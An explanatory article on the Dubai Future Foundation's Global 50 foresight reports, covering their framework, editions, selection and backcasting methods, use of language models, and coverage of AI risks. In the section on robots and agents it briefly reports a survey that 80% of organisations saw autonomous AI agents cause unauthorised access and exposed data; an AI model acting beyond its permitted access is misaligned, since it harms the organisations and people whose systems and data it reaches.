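# The Global 50 reports of the Dubai Future Foundation

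## What are the Global 50 reports, and who publishes them?

The Global 50 is a yearly report on the long-term future. The Dubai Future Foundation, a Dubai government body, has published it since February 2022 under the full title *Future Opportunities Report: The Global 50*. Each edition describes fifty "opportunities", which are ideas for technologies, laws, institutions or services that could improve life over the coming decades. It also describes long-term trends and open questions. The foundation writes for decision-makers in government, business and civil society around the world, and offers the reports on its website in English and Arabic. Five annual editions and three shorter special editions have come out.

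### The Dubai Future Foundation

The Dubai Future Foundation began as a foundation for the Museum of the Future, formed in August 2015 by Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A law on its name followed in 2016, but newspapers disagreed about what it changed. The National, in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid renames Dubai Foundation of the Future*, reported that the museum foundation became the "Dubai Foundation of the Future". Gulf News, in *Law on foundation for Museum of the Future issued* (2016), reported the reverse. The name in use today fits The National's account better. On 24 April 2016, the ruler launched the Dubai Future Foundation as an "independent research endowment foundation" and approved an endowment fund alongside it, according to an official announcement, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid adopts Dubai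 Future Agenda and launches Dubai Future Foundation* (2016).

The foundation is independent in legal form, but Dubai's ruler decides by decree who sits on its board of trustees. The 2025 decree names Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, crown prince of Dubai and the UAE's defence minister, as chair, according to the government press office's announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues decree to restructure the Board of Trustees* (2025). Mohammad Al Gergawi is vice chairman and managing director. He signs the foreword to every annual edition, and the foundation's press releases of 2022 and 2023 also give his title as the UAE's minister of cabinet affairs. Khalfan Belhoul, the chief executive, came from Dubai Holding, an investment group, where he was vice president of strategy, according to his profile at a think tank, Milken Institute's *Khalfan Belhoul*.

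The Dubai Future Foundation has a research arm, Dubai Future Research, but it also has other projects. The first report, *The Global 50* (2022), lists among them the Museum of the Future, a start-up accelerator and a scheme called One Million Arab Coders, and gives the foundation's aim as securing Dubai's standing as a leading city of the future. The report is a piece of research, but it also advertises Dubai as a home for the industries it describes. It is not government policy, and according to a disclaimer in the same edition, its ideas "should not necessarily be adopted or implemented".

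### Foresight and forecasting

The foundation calls the Global 50 a foresight report. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to guide decisions now, whereas a forecast predicts a single outcome that can later be checked. The two are often used together. One entry in the 2022 edition starts from a forecast that as much as a third of humanity could live in desert-like conditions by 2070, then considers whether people could make deserts fertile and what that would take. The stated purpose of that edition was to move readers from asking "What will happen in the future?" to asking how best to prepare, whatever happens.

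The Dubai Future Foundation's *The Global 50* (2023) uses an argument from social science to explain why it doesn't simply predict the future. Once enough people hear a prediction about society, they act on it, either to profit from it or to protect themselves, and their actions change the outcome. A social prediction therefore holds only for a while, and nobody knows for how long. The argument works well for markets and politics but less well for slow processes such as the ageing of a population. The foundation seems to agree, since the same edition treats some long-run trends as predictable enough to assign them probabilities.

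The foundation has not always kept to its own distinction. In the 2022 foreword, Al Gergawi wrote that most of the opportunities were likely to come about within fifty years, a forecast that nobody can check before 2072. The fifth edition, Dubai Future Foundation's *The Global 50* (2026), is more careful. It treats each opportunity as a preferable future, one that people would want whether or not it is likely, and gives no estimate of how soon any might arrive.

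Foresight is also a loosely defined job. For the third edition of the Dubai Future Foundation's *The Global 50* (2024), the researchers looked at 30 randomly selected LinkedIn advertisements for work in foresight, future studies or scenario planning. More than half of the jobs had neither "foresight" nor "future studies" in the title and were in strategy, planning or development departments, which presumably also receive reports like this one.

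### The basic terms

Five terms recur in the reports, and the 2026 edition has the most recent definitions.

An **opportunity** is an idea, product or service that would benefit growth, prosperity or well-being if someone realised it. Growth means rising output of goods and services. Prosperity means a life of dignity and stability, free from poverty and harm, and well-being means good mental and physical health and satisfaction with life. An idea that would do harm on balance is not an opportunity under this definition, so the first edition covers risks separately, in a short paragraph in each entry. The entry on plastic-eating microbes, for example, mentions toxic gases building up in waste systems.

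An **assumption** is a trend that the foundation expects to last for several decades. The five assumptions are that people will live longer and in better health, the climate will keep changing, inequality will continue, technology will keep advancing, and countries will still depend on one another.

An **uncertainty** is a question whose answer could lead to very different futures. The foundation draws each one as a line between two extremes, and countries can be at different points along it. There are again five uncertainties. Will countries cooperate through shared institutions or split into rival poles? Will values converge or diverge? Will technology multiply what people can do or come to control them? Will nature recover or degrade? Will the systems that economies rely on prove resilient or fragile? Technology appears under both headings because the foundation assumes that it will advance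 but leaves open whether people will be better off for it.

A **megatrend** is a broad pattern of change that should affect most countries and several industries for about a decade or more. Each report lists ten, including a materials revolution and life with autonomous robots. Because megatrends are shorter-lived than assumptions, the foundation reviews them every year, and a topic can move between the two categories. In 2026 it decided that progress in energy had become inseparable from general technological progress, so it merged the energy megatrend into the assumption about technology and replaced it with a new megatrend on finance and monetary systems.

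Finally, **scope** classifies each opportunity by how far off it is, from within reach to transitional to visionary. The labels don't specify dates. When the foundation reviewed its older ideas for the 2026 edition, it moved six from visionary to transitional.

### Four editions, 200 opportunities

The first edition dates from 10 February 2022, when the regional news site Al Bawaba carried the press release, *Dubai Future Foundation Identifies 50 Global Opportunities* (2022). The world was still recovering from the COVID-19 pandemic, and the introduction argued that vaccines and video calls were available when people needed them because innovators had spent earlier decades thinking ahead. The report suggested several uses for its fifty ideas, including finding investments and testing a strategy for gaps. It also cautioned that some countries would gain more than others, and that "risks often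 travel faster than benefits".

The foundation sorted the ideas into five categories by subject. Dubai Future Foundation's *Future Opportunities Report* (2022), which announced the edition, uses different names for them, such as "human relation with technology" for Systems Optimised, and gives the number of nature entries as seven, although the report has six.

The foundation launched the second edition a year later at the World Government Summit, a yearly gathering of governments in Dubai (Dubai Future Foundation press release, 2023). Arab News' *Dubai Future Foundation report charts 50 future opportunities at WGS* (2023) gives the date as 14 February 2023. In the 2023 edition, the foundation said it was repeating the same formula in more depth to promote growth, prosperity and well-being. One category changed. Systems Optimised was replaced by Collaboration Advanced, which covered new ways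 for people to work with each other, across generations, and with machines.

That category lasted one year. In the third edition, from March 2024, the Dubai Future Foundation brought back Systems Optimised and explained that collaboration now belonged in every entry, since many of the ideas would fail without it. The edition also added a list of signals for each end of each uncertainty, so that readers could track which way things were moving. For instance, stagnating membership of international organisations would point towards a world of rival poles.

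The fourth edition came out in March 2025, and the government's press office announced it in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation launches the fourth edition of Future Opportunities*. The edition kept the 2024 categories and added the fifth assumption, on global interdependence. Al Gergawi's foreword to Dubai Future Foundation's *The Global 50* (2025) presents the report as a roadmap for using the opportunities.

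The weight of the categories shifted more than their names did, as a count of the entries in each table of contents shows:

| Category | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Reimagined | 7 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Nature Restored | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Societies Empowered | 11 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Systems Optimised | 13 | – | 13 | 10 |
| Collaboration Advanced | – | 11 | – | – |
| Transformational | 13 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

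Each of these editions added fifty new entries, giving the foundation's total of 200. In 2025 the foundation said they could inspire over 1,000 ideas and initiatives. The entries are not quite 200 separate ideas. "Energy Without End", on nuclear fusion, is in the first edition, and "Energy Without End 2.0" is in the fourth.

The titles are playful and often give little away, so here is one idea from each year:

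- "International Space Stations – for the Sea" (2022) proposes an independent supranational body to protect and restore ocean life in international waters.
- "Infinite 'Solar' Energy" (2023) imagines solar arrays floating in space that send power to Earth around the clock.
- "Organ Printing" (2024) would have hospitals print organs for transplant from the patient's own cells.
- "Public Publications" (2025) would put the world's scientific papers on open, central platforms.

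### From ideas to action

Unlike the earlier editions, the fifth, published in July 2026, revisits old opportunities. Readers had often asked the Dubai Future Foundation what should happen after someone identifies an opportunity, and roughly how long it would take. In response, the foundation "shifted the conversation this year from ideas to action". It reviewed where 49 of the earlier opportunities stand today and sketched a path towards each. Going by their titles, seven come from 2022, fourteen from 2023, eighteen from 2024 and ten from 2025. The fifth edition does not update the other 151.

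The only new opportunity in the fifth edition is "national cognitive potential", which the foundation first presented at its Dubai Future Forum in 2025. It is about what would follow if the ability of a country's people to think, innovate and collaborate at scale became one of the nation's most valuable resources. The foundation's press release for the fifth edition describes all fifty opportunities as coming from previous editions, but the report is right to treat this one as new, since no such title appears in the first four.

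The first four Global 50 reports explained what each opportunity is and why it matters. The fifth covers what action could further an opportunity and who could act. The foundation explains the difference using two terms from the literature on innovation. It associates the first four reports with value creation, which means coming up with something people would find useful, and the fifth with value capture, which means turning that into profit for a company or public benefit for a government.

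This also explains why the old categories disappeared. The fifth edition groups its entries into five pillars, based on how someone might capture their value: New Definitions of Value (11 entries), New Markets (5), Technologies (16), Partnerships (5) and Agility (13). This is a little awkward for readers interested in a particular subject. "Clothes that Care", "Organ Printing" and "The Power of Radio" were all listed under health in 2024, but are in three different pillars in 2026.

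The foundation describes four roles for those who could act. An observer monitors a possible development, an anticipator prepares for it, an enabler contributes to it and a leader shapes it. The foundation believes every organisation should at least observe. The edition also covers funding, since an idea without money remains an aspiration. It only partly meets readers' requests for timelines, because the foundation holds that the speed depends on conditions such as the maturity of the technologies involved.

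### The special editions

Between the annual reports, the foundation has published three special editions, each on a theme. They do not add to the total of 200 because they draw on entries that had already appeared, as the fifth edition later did.

The first came out in November 2023, shortly before Dubai hosted COP28, the United Nations climate conference. It highlighted 12 opportunities, directly or indirectly linked to nature, that could help limit climate change or cope with it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation launches special COP28 edition of Global 50 report*.

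The second, from September 2024, dealt with young people and future generations. The foundation timed it for the United Nations Summit of the Future in New York, according to the Business Wire press release *Dubai Future Foundation Issues Special 'Global 50' Report on Youth* (2024). In the report, *The Global 50 Youth and Future Generations* (2024), 14 experts from the UAE and abroad commented on opportunities from the first three annual editions. The foundation's web page, *A Special Report on future opportunities Empowering Youth and Future Generations*, gives the number of opportunities as 14 too and names several, including "All-Generation Directorships" and "School for Wisdom". At least three of the 14 returned in the 2026 annual report.

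The third, Dubai Future Foundation's *The Global 50 Special Edition* (2025), appeared in December 2025 with the subtitle "Global Solutions and Shared Futures". Its theme is international cooperation, and it again presents 14 opportunities, this time ones that countries could pursue together. Arabian Business, in *Dubai Future Foundation maps 14 solutions to reshape humanity's future*, says they were selected from more than 200 "future scenarios", but the four annual editions then in print contained exactly 200 entries, which the foundation calls opportunities.

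## How are the fifty opportunities chosen and worked out?

The Dubai Future Foundation works from the general to the particular. It starts with the five assumptions and five uncertainties, moves on to the ten megatrends, and ends with the opportunities, which are things people could do in the world these describe.

Each opportunity has labels that link it to the other layers, normally one main megatrend and two uncertainties. "Clothes that Care", about fabrics that release vitamins through the skin, has Advanced Health and Nutrition as its megatrend and technology and systems as its uncertainties. The framework serves more to classify opportunities than to derive them. The labels make it easy to find related ideas, but a reader could not get from a megatrend about health to the idea of putting vitamins in clothes.

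The ten megatrends in the Dubai Future Foundation's 2026 edition cover materials, data, technological vulnerabilities, finance, ecosystems, a borderless economy, digital realities, robots and automation, "future humanity", and health and nutrition. For each one, the foundation also describes three "areas of future opportunity", such as recycling the 13,000 or more aircraft that it expects to become available over the next 20 years. These short sketches don't count towards the fifty opportunities.

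### Why energy lost its place

The foundation revises the megatrends more openly than any other part of the framework. In 2026 it replaced Energy Boundaries with Redefining Finance and Monetary Systems, which covers digital currencies, new payment systems and tokenisation (turning an asset into digital units that people can trade).

The Dubai Future Foundation argues that energy has "matured" into part of general technological progress. It supports this with a forecast that renewables will supply more than two-thirds of electricity by 2050, up from a third in 2025, and with the claim that 91% of new renewable projects are cheaper than fossil-fuel alternatives. It also admits that none of 45 climate indicators aligned with the Paris Agreement is on track for 2030.

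It is reasonable to treat energy as a long-term matter for this reason, but that hardly justifies dropping it from the list, because data and robotics are just as hard to separate from general technological progress and both are still megatrends. The list's fixed length may matter more. The Dubai Future Foundation explains in its separate *Megatrends 2026* report that the list is not exhaustive and that it presents ten megatrends every year, so a new topic can enter only if an old one leaves or two merge. The foundation gives no threshold that a trend must pass to qualify, such as a growth rate or a number of countries, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that a megatrend was wrongly chosen.

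The change also hasn't reached every entry. At least five in the 2026 edition, including "Next-Gen Geothermal" and "Space as Storage", still list the old energy megatrend as their most significant. "Balanced Books", which imagines a world without monetary policy, is under the data megatrend rather than the new one on finance.

### What the foundation read, and whom it asked

For the 2026 edition, the Dubai Future Foundation reviewed other organisations' reports, held discussions about the uncertainties, and studied the chosen opportunities more closely.

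The review began with 185 reports on trends or the future from 64 publishers. The foundation collected reports from as many regions as it could, whatever their quality, then checked them for completeness, credibility and authenticity. It kept 52 reports from 38 publishers for detailed study, all issued between August 2024 and September 2025. The review supplied material for the assumptions, uncertainties and megatrends. One weakness is that a theme that appears in many of the 52 reports may come from only a few original studies, because organisations that write about trends read each other's work.

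The foundation then held 11 roundtables between July 2025 and January 2026, with 174 participants. The roundtables followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The questions were broad, such as what the world might look like in 50 years regardless of where it is today. Staff drew themes from anonymised transcripts and compared these themes with the review. In January 2026 they also sent a survey to the participants and to a group of outside advisers called the Global 50 experts, and 70 people replied. The survey closed on 15 January, five days before the last roundtable period ended, so staff could not use it to follow up on everything the participants discussed.

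This process produced no new uncertainties, but it showed the foundation which way participants leaned. On international cooperation, they saw a world of rival powers today but tended to believe that shared institutions would eventually return in a new form. On systems, some groups expected fragility to prevail in the long term. The foundation reports these leanings without percentages, so a reader can't tell whether "tended to" means 55% of participants or 90%.

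### Who the experts were

The Dubai Future Foundation's press release for the fifth edition describes roundtables with "more than 180 experts". The report gives a slightly lower figure of 174 and calls them "experts and community members", which suggests that not all of them were experts.

The acknowledgements list about 180 people who joined the roundtables, answered the survey or supported the foundation more generally. The press release's figure may come from this list. Of these people, 45 belong to a foresight network open only to the Dubai government, with members from the police, the courts, the airports and the health authority. Another 45 are listed under The Knowledge Society, an innovation programme for teenagers aged 13 to 17, although that group includes former students and the programme's director. Eight are students from universities in the UAE. The rest include investors, start-up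 founders, professional futurists and academics from several countries.

Such a mixture is useful because, according to the Dubai Future Foundation, people who work in foresight tend to simplify the future, fall back on what worked before and project familiar patterns forward. The Foundation wanted participants from different places, cultures and sectors, with different levels of expertise, and it asked facilitators to challenge what people said so that groups didn't simply agree. It also adapted the sessions for younger participants. A 15-year-old has a larger stake in the world of 2076 than most professors and may well ask different questions.

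But people who raise good questions don't necessarily make good estimates, and calling everyone an expert blurs that difference. The foundation also found the participants through its own communities, so they were unlikely to include anyone who thinks the whole exercise is misguided. The roundtables were about the uncertainties, and nothing in the methodology gives the participants a say in which opportunities the foundation selected.

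### Choosing 49 out of 200

The foundation first assigned each of the 200 earlier opportunities to one of its five pillars. It took the idea of the pillars from research on how companies, cities and public bodies turn innovations into lasting benefits, for instance through patents, partnerships or public trust. It then chose 49 of the opportunities for closer study.

The Dubai Future Foundation gives three rules for the selection:

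- It favoured ideas that it classed as transitional or visionary, which depend on major social and technological developments, over those within reach.
- Each idea had to affect at least five sectors.
- Each idea had to resonate with readers around the world.

The second rule is easy to satisfy. "Multipurpose Wheels", about car wheels, passes because the foundation counts chemicals, construction, manufacturing and materials along with the motor industry. The third is a matter of taste. The rules presumably left many more than 49 candidates, and the foundation publishes no scores or ranking to explain why it chose one visionary idea over another. Its staff seem to have used their own judgement. That is normal for a report of this kind, but a place among the fifty is therefore not evidence that an idea beat 151 others on merit.

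### Working backwards

For each chosen idea, the staff researched the current situation and then used backcasting, which means starting with a future that someone wants and working out what would have to come before it, step by step, back to the present. This approach is normative, whereas many foresight methods are exploratory, meaning that they start from the present and are used to work out what might happen.

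Every pathway in the 2026 edition has four stages, the last of which is the preferable future itself. The foundation also lists the "necessary enablers" that the idea needs to move from stage to stage, and the challenges that someone would have to solve.

It also suggests ways to fund each stage, chosen from 16 instruments. These range from simple grants, where the innovator keeps full ownership, to venture capital, where an investor may take 15–40% of the company. Less familiar instruments fall in between. With a revenue-dependent grant, the recipient pays back a share of future revenue and owes nothing if there isn't any. With a social impact bond, investors pay for a social programme and the government repays them only if it works. Financial experts tested whether the instruments suited the sector, the risk and the stage. The entries don't estimate how much money any stage would need.

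The Dubai Future Foundation discusses three criticisms of backcasting. Some people regard it as a strategy tool rather than a foresight method, and the foundation accepts it as both. It takes a lot of time and resources, which the foundation says is true of every foresight method. It can also oversimplify the route and discourage people from considering other futures. To address this last criticism, the foundation notes in each entry that the pathway is one of many. It also advises decision-makers to do their own backcasting with other people before they act.

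A note doesn't fully solve the problem, as "Telepossible" shows. This entry is about what would happen if teleportation became a reality. Its first three stages cover quantum networks, which can transfer the state of a particle of light from one place to another and are making real progress. In the fourth stage, people are teleporting living organisms. The list of enablers fills the gap with "breakthrough physics enabling matter teleportation", but nobody knows how to do this. Because a backcast assumes its destination, it will always produce a path, whether or not that path can be followed.

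### One entry from start to finish

"Public Publications", first published in 2025, is a more practical example, and the foundation uses it to show readers how to navigate the report.

The entry opens with the question "What if academic publishing became truly open?" A summary describes a central platform that would give everyone access to research, supported by AI and blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter). Labels give the entry's scope as transitional, its main megatrend as Borderless World – Fluid Economies, and its uncertainties as collaboration and systems. The entry also briefly lists benefits, such as faster research, and risks, such as poor quality and unauthorised commercial use.

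The next part explains why the idea matters. Free-to-read (open-access) articles grew from 23% of the world's total in 2003 to about 51% in 2022. But according to the Dubai Future Foundation's review of the current situation, open access has often moved the cost from readers to authors. Journals commonly charge authors $1,500 to $2,500 per article, and *Nature* charges up to $12,850. (The report also includes a version of this entry as a guide with explanatory notes, where the figure for *Nature* is $12,690.) Five traditional publishers control half of global research output, with profit margins above 30%.

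Then comes the pathway:

1. **Foundation.** The World Intellectual Property Organization and others agree on a charter for open publishing and launch a hub to certify research.
2. **Demonstration.** Countries and institutions connect to the hub in pilot projects, and its users begin to govern it through an online organisation that runs on automated rules.
3. **Governance.** Companies, governments and institutions around the world pay for licences. The hub enforces standards, removes fraudulent authors and shares revenue with authors, reviewers and platforms.
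4. **Adoption.** Most nations use the hub, and publishing without fees becomes the norm.

The foundation labels the first stage "present day", although the charter it would like to see does not exist. The enablers include money to build the hub, an independent body to govern it, and a decision by major research funders to make certification compulsory. The challenges include making old research machine-readable, keeping terminology accurate across languages, and "publisher pushback".

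That last item is surely the most important. Companies with margins above 30% have a strong reason to resist a free competitor, and the pathway goes from pilot projects to worldwide licensing without explaining how anyone would overcome that resistance. The compulsory certification might overcome it, since researchers follow their funders' rules, but then the plan depends on one enabler out of four. The funding advice doesn't help much either. It lists grants, staged grants, prizes and crowdfunding at all four stages, including the one where most of the world has adopted the hub and licence fees are supposed to fund it.

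Finally, readers choose a role by answering two questions, starting with whether the opportunity fits their goals. Readers whose goals it fits are leaders if they could actively shape it within 12 months, and anticipators otherwise. The rest are enablers if they would gain anything tangible from taking part, and observers otherwise. For "Public Publications", a large research funder could be a leader, since it can change its own rules. A small university that favours open access but has no influence over publishers would be an anticipator. A translation company with no interest in publishing reform could still earn money as an enabler.

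This is a sensible way to decide how much time to spend on an idea. But the foundation also ties each role to a kind of future, so that the same outcome is "preferable" for a leader, "probable" for an anticipator, "possible" for an enabler and "plausible" for an observer. This is confusing because the probability of open publishing, for example, doesn't depend on who is reading about it.

### What the language models did

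The foundation used one large language model to help review the reports, and a single model to find themes in the roundtable transcripts. For the pathways it used three different models, to bring in other perspectives, manage bias and improve the lists of enablers and challenges. Staff looked at what the models' answers had in common. The foundation says that seeing where the pathways had similar enablers and challenges strengthened "the rigour of our analysis", and that the main intellectual work, including the writing, remained grounded in human expertise.

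Agreement between three models makes a list more reliable to the extent that they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each model wrongly includes a certain enabler one time in five. If the errors are independent, all three will make the same mistake only once in 125 times, and agreement is strong evidence. If all three picked up the mistake from the same texts, they could agree on it as often as one time in five, and the second and third models would add nothing. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so their errors are probably only partly independent, and the foundation doesn't report any test of how independent they are.

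Agreement between the models also favours obvious challenges. Cybersecurity is listed as a challenge for public goods, solar farms in space, automated monetary policy, quantum networks and water meters. It is a fair concern in each case, but so it is for almost anything that uses computers. A challenge that only one model raised and a specialist then confirmed might be more useful. Three models can help catch omissions, but they can't replace a person who knows the field. Financial experts checked the funding, but the foundation doesn't say that specialists in each subject checked the lists of challenges.

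The foundation does at least disclose its use of AI. The 2026 edition carries its Human–Machine Collaboration icons, which show the part that machines played in a publication. One group of icons covers the assumptions, uncertainties and megatrends and another covers the opportunities, which fits the different uses of AI described in the methodology. The 2025 edition had a "GenAI" mark on the entry "Aqua Tech", about desalination, presumably because AI had helped to produce it. These labels are better than no disclosure, but they apply to whole sections or entries, so a reader of "Public Publications" can't tell which of its four enablers came from a person and which from a model.

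### Can anyone check the results?

The Dubai Future Foundation gives no dates or probabilities for the 2026 entries. Their speed depends on outside conditions, which is a good reason not to name a year but less of a reason to avoid probabilities, since those are meant to express this kind of uncertainty. A forecaster could give a 10% chance that most nations will adopt a publishing hub by 2040, and others could disagree.

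The scope labels come closest to a forecast. In the 2025 edition, the Dubai Future Foundation gave each label a rough horizon of two to three years for ideas within reach, up to ten years for transitional ones and more than ten for visionary ones. If the same horizons apply to the older editions, the ideas from 2022 and 2023 that were within reach should have become relevant by now, and someone could count how many have. But the 2026 selection mostly leaves these ideas out, so the fifth edition can't serve as a score of the first four, even though it looks back at them. The foundation chose mostly unfinished ideas because it wanted to show people what to do next.

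The edition frankly describes each idea's current state. For example, clothes that supply a day's nutrients are not on sale, and carbon-based membranes for desalination are still at the research stage. The foundation also says that many areas of opportunity in its older megatrends "have not (yet) materialised".

The foundation came closest to assessing its past judgements when it moved six entries from visionary to transitional. Its general explanation is that technology or social and economic conditions had changed. For "Infinite 'Solar' Energy", on solar farms in space, there has been technical progress. In 2023 a device from the California Institute of Technology sent power wirelessly from space to Earth for the first time, and launch costs fell from about $20,000 per kilogram in the late twentieth century to $1,400 in 2018. For "Higher Paths", which would replace fixed-length degrees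 with proof of competence, there is more pressure for change than actual progress. Universities are short of money and AI is changing what students need to learn, but the foundation itself says that reform is too slow to keep up.

Neither entry explains why these facts justify the new label, which seems optimistic for solar power in particular. The pathway ends with giant plants in orbit supplying up to 90% of energy generation, and one successful demonstration is weak evidence for anything like that within ten years. The label makes more sense if it refers to the first working plants, but the foundation doesn't specify which stage of a pathway the scope describes.

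## What do the reports say about AI and its risks?

The Dubai Future Foundation mostly treats AI as a tool that makes other opportunities possible, such as discovering new materials or running solar farms in space. The risks it discusses are mainly crime, lost jobs, unequal access and people thinking less for themselves. It says much less about AI systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them, although participants in its roundtables raised a similar worry.

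### "Advanced machine intelligence"

The reports often use the term "advanced machine intelligence" where most people would write "AI". The 2026 glossary defines it as a product of algorithms, data and processing power that lets computers learn from data, model vast datasets and carry out complex tasks. The definition includes quantum computing, which is a little odd because a quantum computer doesn't have to learn anything.

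The 2023 edition of the Dubai Future Foundation's report imagines advanced machine intelligence positioning solar panels in orbit, picking promising business ideas for investors and helping officials adjust social programmes in real time. The term is so broad that it hides differences in risk between these uses. A badly adjusted social programme could leave a family without support, which is more serious than the energy wasted by a badly positioned panel.

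The 2026 glossary also defines narrower terms. Agentic AI works autonomously on specific tasks across websites and applications. A frontier model is a large, highly advanced model on which developers build other AI products. The foundation adds that such models pose "new risks" but doesn't specify them.

### From "Rights for Bots" to generative AI

The reports have covered AI since the first edition in 2022, which included entries called "Rights for Bots" and "Governance by Machine" and mentioned machine-run companies in its introduction. "Rights for Bots" was the only one of that year's fifty ideas that the foundation linked mainly to its megatrend on autonomous robots.

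In 2023, at least eleven entries listed artificial intelligence as a trend to watch. In one of them, "AI at the Whiteboard", machines identify the innovations most likely to succeed, which makes venture funding less volatile. In another, "Humans versus Machine", people have jobs challenging machines and counterbalancing their logic. The second idea could correct a weakness in the first, because investors who all rely on similar systems would tend to back similar companies and miss the same good ideas.

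"Calling Out Herd Mentality", also from 2023, proposes using AI and social psychology to reduce groupthink. The foundation chose this idea again for the 2026 edition. But another 2026 entry, "A Wide World of Data", warns that AI models may eventually converge. If they do, a committee that consults an AI system might only replace its own groupthink with groupthink shared by every other committee.

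The 2023 edition came out less than three months after the launch of ChatGPT, but the word "generative" first appeared in the title of an "area of future opportunity" in 2024, according to the foundation's list of past areas. The foundation placed that area, "Generative 'Realities'", under Digital Realities, the megatrend about immersive virtual worlds.

The 2025 areas included "Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence", under the data megatrend. Multimodal systems handle several kinds of material, such as text and images, and explainable systems give users understandable information about how they reach their results. Another 2025 area covered AI personhood, or whether the law could treat an AI system as a person, as it already treats companies. This returned to the theme of "Rights for Bots", and in 2026 the foundation still expects growing contact between people and robots to raise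 questions about robot rights.

In 2026, the foundation reported that generative AI had attracted $170.9 billion of private investment worldwide in 2025 and that one in four jobs is exposed to it. The foundation also reported that 9.6% of women's jobs are at high risk of automation, compared with 3.5% of men's.

### In every megatrend, with none of its own

AI appears in all ten megatrends of the 2026 edition, though sometimes only in passing:

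| Megatrend | Example of AI's part in it |
|---|---|
| Materials Revolution | AI designs materials that existing standards struggle to classify |
| Boundless Multidimensional Data | Countries adopt different rules for AI and data |
| Technological Vulnerabilities | Criminals use AI to coordinate and commit crimes |
| Redefining Finance and Monetary Systems | Banks detect fraud with AI, but many organisations can't fully explain their models' outputs |
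| Evolving Ecosystems | AI maps fungal networks in soil |
| Borderless World – Fluid Economies | AI could double the speed of research in science and software |
| Digital Realities | Smart glasses use AI |
| Life with Autonomous Robots and Automation | Robots and software agents work with less human direction |
| Future Humanity | AI changes work and perhaps what people need |
| Advanced Health and Nutrition | 48% of clinicians use AI for work, but only 16% for clinical decisions |

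AI has no megatrend of its own. The foundation removed energy from the list of megatrends because it had become inseparable from technological progress in general, and it could make the same argument about AI. The assumption that technology will keep advancing already includes competition between countries over AI investment.

The arrangement works well for readers who want to know what AI might do for soil or banking, but less well for judging how dangerous AI could be, because the foundation never weighs the risks against each other. AI's demand for electricity, for example, appears in a box about energy. A typical AI-focused data centre can use as much power as 100,000 homes, and the foundation expects data centres' total consumption to more than double by 2030.

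### Cybercrime and unapproved AI

The foundation describes the harm from AI most concretely under Technological Vulnerabilities. Between March 2024 and February 2025, attackers used AI in one in six data breaches. The engineering firm Arup lost $25.5 million to a deepfake attack, in which criminals use AI to imitate a real person's face or voice. The foundation expects losses from AI-enabled fraud to reach $40 billion by 2027.

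Some of the danger comes from employees who use AI without approval or oversight, which is called "shadow AI". They may mean no harm, for example when they paste a confidential contract into an unapproved chatbot. According to the foundation, shadow AI caused breaches at 20% of organisations and added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach, which was $4.4 million.

The foundation also reports that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to AI, but it gives no figure for organisations without a breach. If 97% of those lacked controls too, the statistic would not be evidence that controls work.

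AI also helps defenders. Organisations that used AI and automation dealt with breaches in 204 days rather than 284, and saved $1.9 million. They may already have had better security teams, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

### Robots and agents

Under Life with Autonomous Robots and Automation, the foundation says robots are spreading quickly but still have basic limitations. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, about twice as many as ten years earlier. Humanoid robots now sell for as little as $1,400, but their batteries last about two hours. Swarm robots, which organise themselves as bees or fish do, are not yet used commercially, partly because people find it hard to trust machines whose collective decisions they can't predict.

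In a short passage on agentic AI, the foundation says that autonomous agents may carry out up to 15% of daily work by 2028, from cybersecurity to system monitoring. It describes an Amazon Web Services scheme that classifies an AI system's agency as none, prescribed, supervised or full. It also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations had already experienced increased operational risks from agents, including unauthorised access and exposed data.

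Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. For the 15%, the foundation cites a November 2025 Thomson Reuters article about governing agents, and for the 80%, an October 2025 McKinsey guide for technology leaders. Thomson Reuters sells AI products and McKinsey sells advice on using them. The figures may still be right, but the foundation presents both imprecisely. "Up to 15%" would be true even if agents did only 2% of daily work, and it isn't clear whether the share refers to hours, tasks or decisions. The foundation doesn't name the survey behind the 80% or say how many people responded.

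The wording of a figure can also change within a single entry. In the text of "School for Wisdom", which is about teaching good judgement, AI is expected to displace or redefine "up to 40%" of jobs. In large type on the same page, the figure is 40%, without "up to", and includes jobs that are only "impacted".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published four months after the fifth edition, reports measurements of coding agents in the company's own AI research that can be compared with the forecast. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

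These are success rates, so they don't show that agents do 46% of the work at OpenAI, and an AI company isn't a typical workplace. Still, they show how quickly a forecast for 2028 could become outdated. The average also hides large differences between tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A manager can't use the foundation's single figure for "daily work" to decide which tasks to hand over.

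Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers' use of coding agents can cost $23,000 a day. The foundation doesn't discuss cost in its passage on agents, but in "The Good Economy" it sensibly points out that AI's effect on knowledge work will depend on how autonomous AI becomes and whether there is enough computing power to meet demand.

### Work and human needs

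"The Good Economy" also has the most careful argument about jobs. When AI is about as capable as ordinary workers, it displaces them from routine work, which harms the least knowledgeable most. When it is about as capable as the specialists who solve harder problems, it can help both the least and the most knowledgeable, because workers can get expert help from a machine. So better AI could reduce inequality between workers after weaker AI had increased it, though this would only help those who still have jobs.

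Elsewhere the foundation reports that young Americans are struggling to find entry-level jobs because AI is automating many of the tasks they would have done. In response, "School for Wisdom" recommends critical thinking and problem-solving, which the foundation expects to matter more, while combining and summarising information will matter less. But OpenAI's agents are already completing research tasks that involve much problem-solving, so these skills may not protect workers from automation.

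The foundation also considers how AI might affect human needs, using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which places basic needs such as food at the bottom and fulfilling one's potential at the top. AI could help meet basic needs through precision farming, water purification and better energy grids. It could also let more people fulfill their potential, or show that social needs are more fundamental than Maslow believed.

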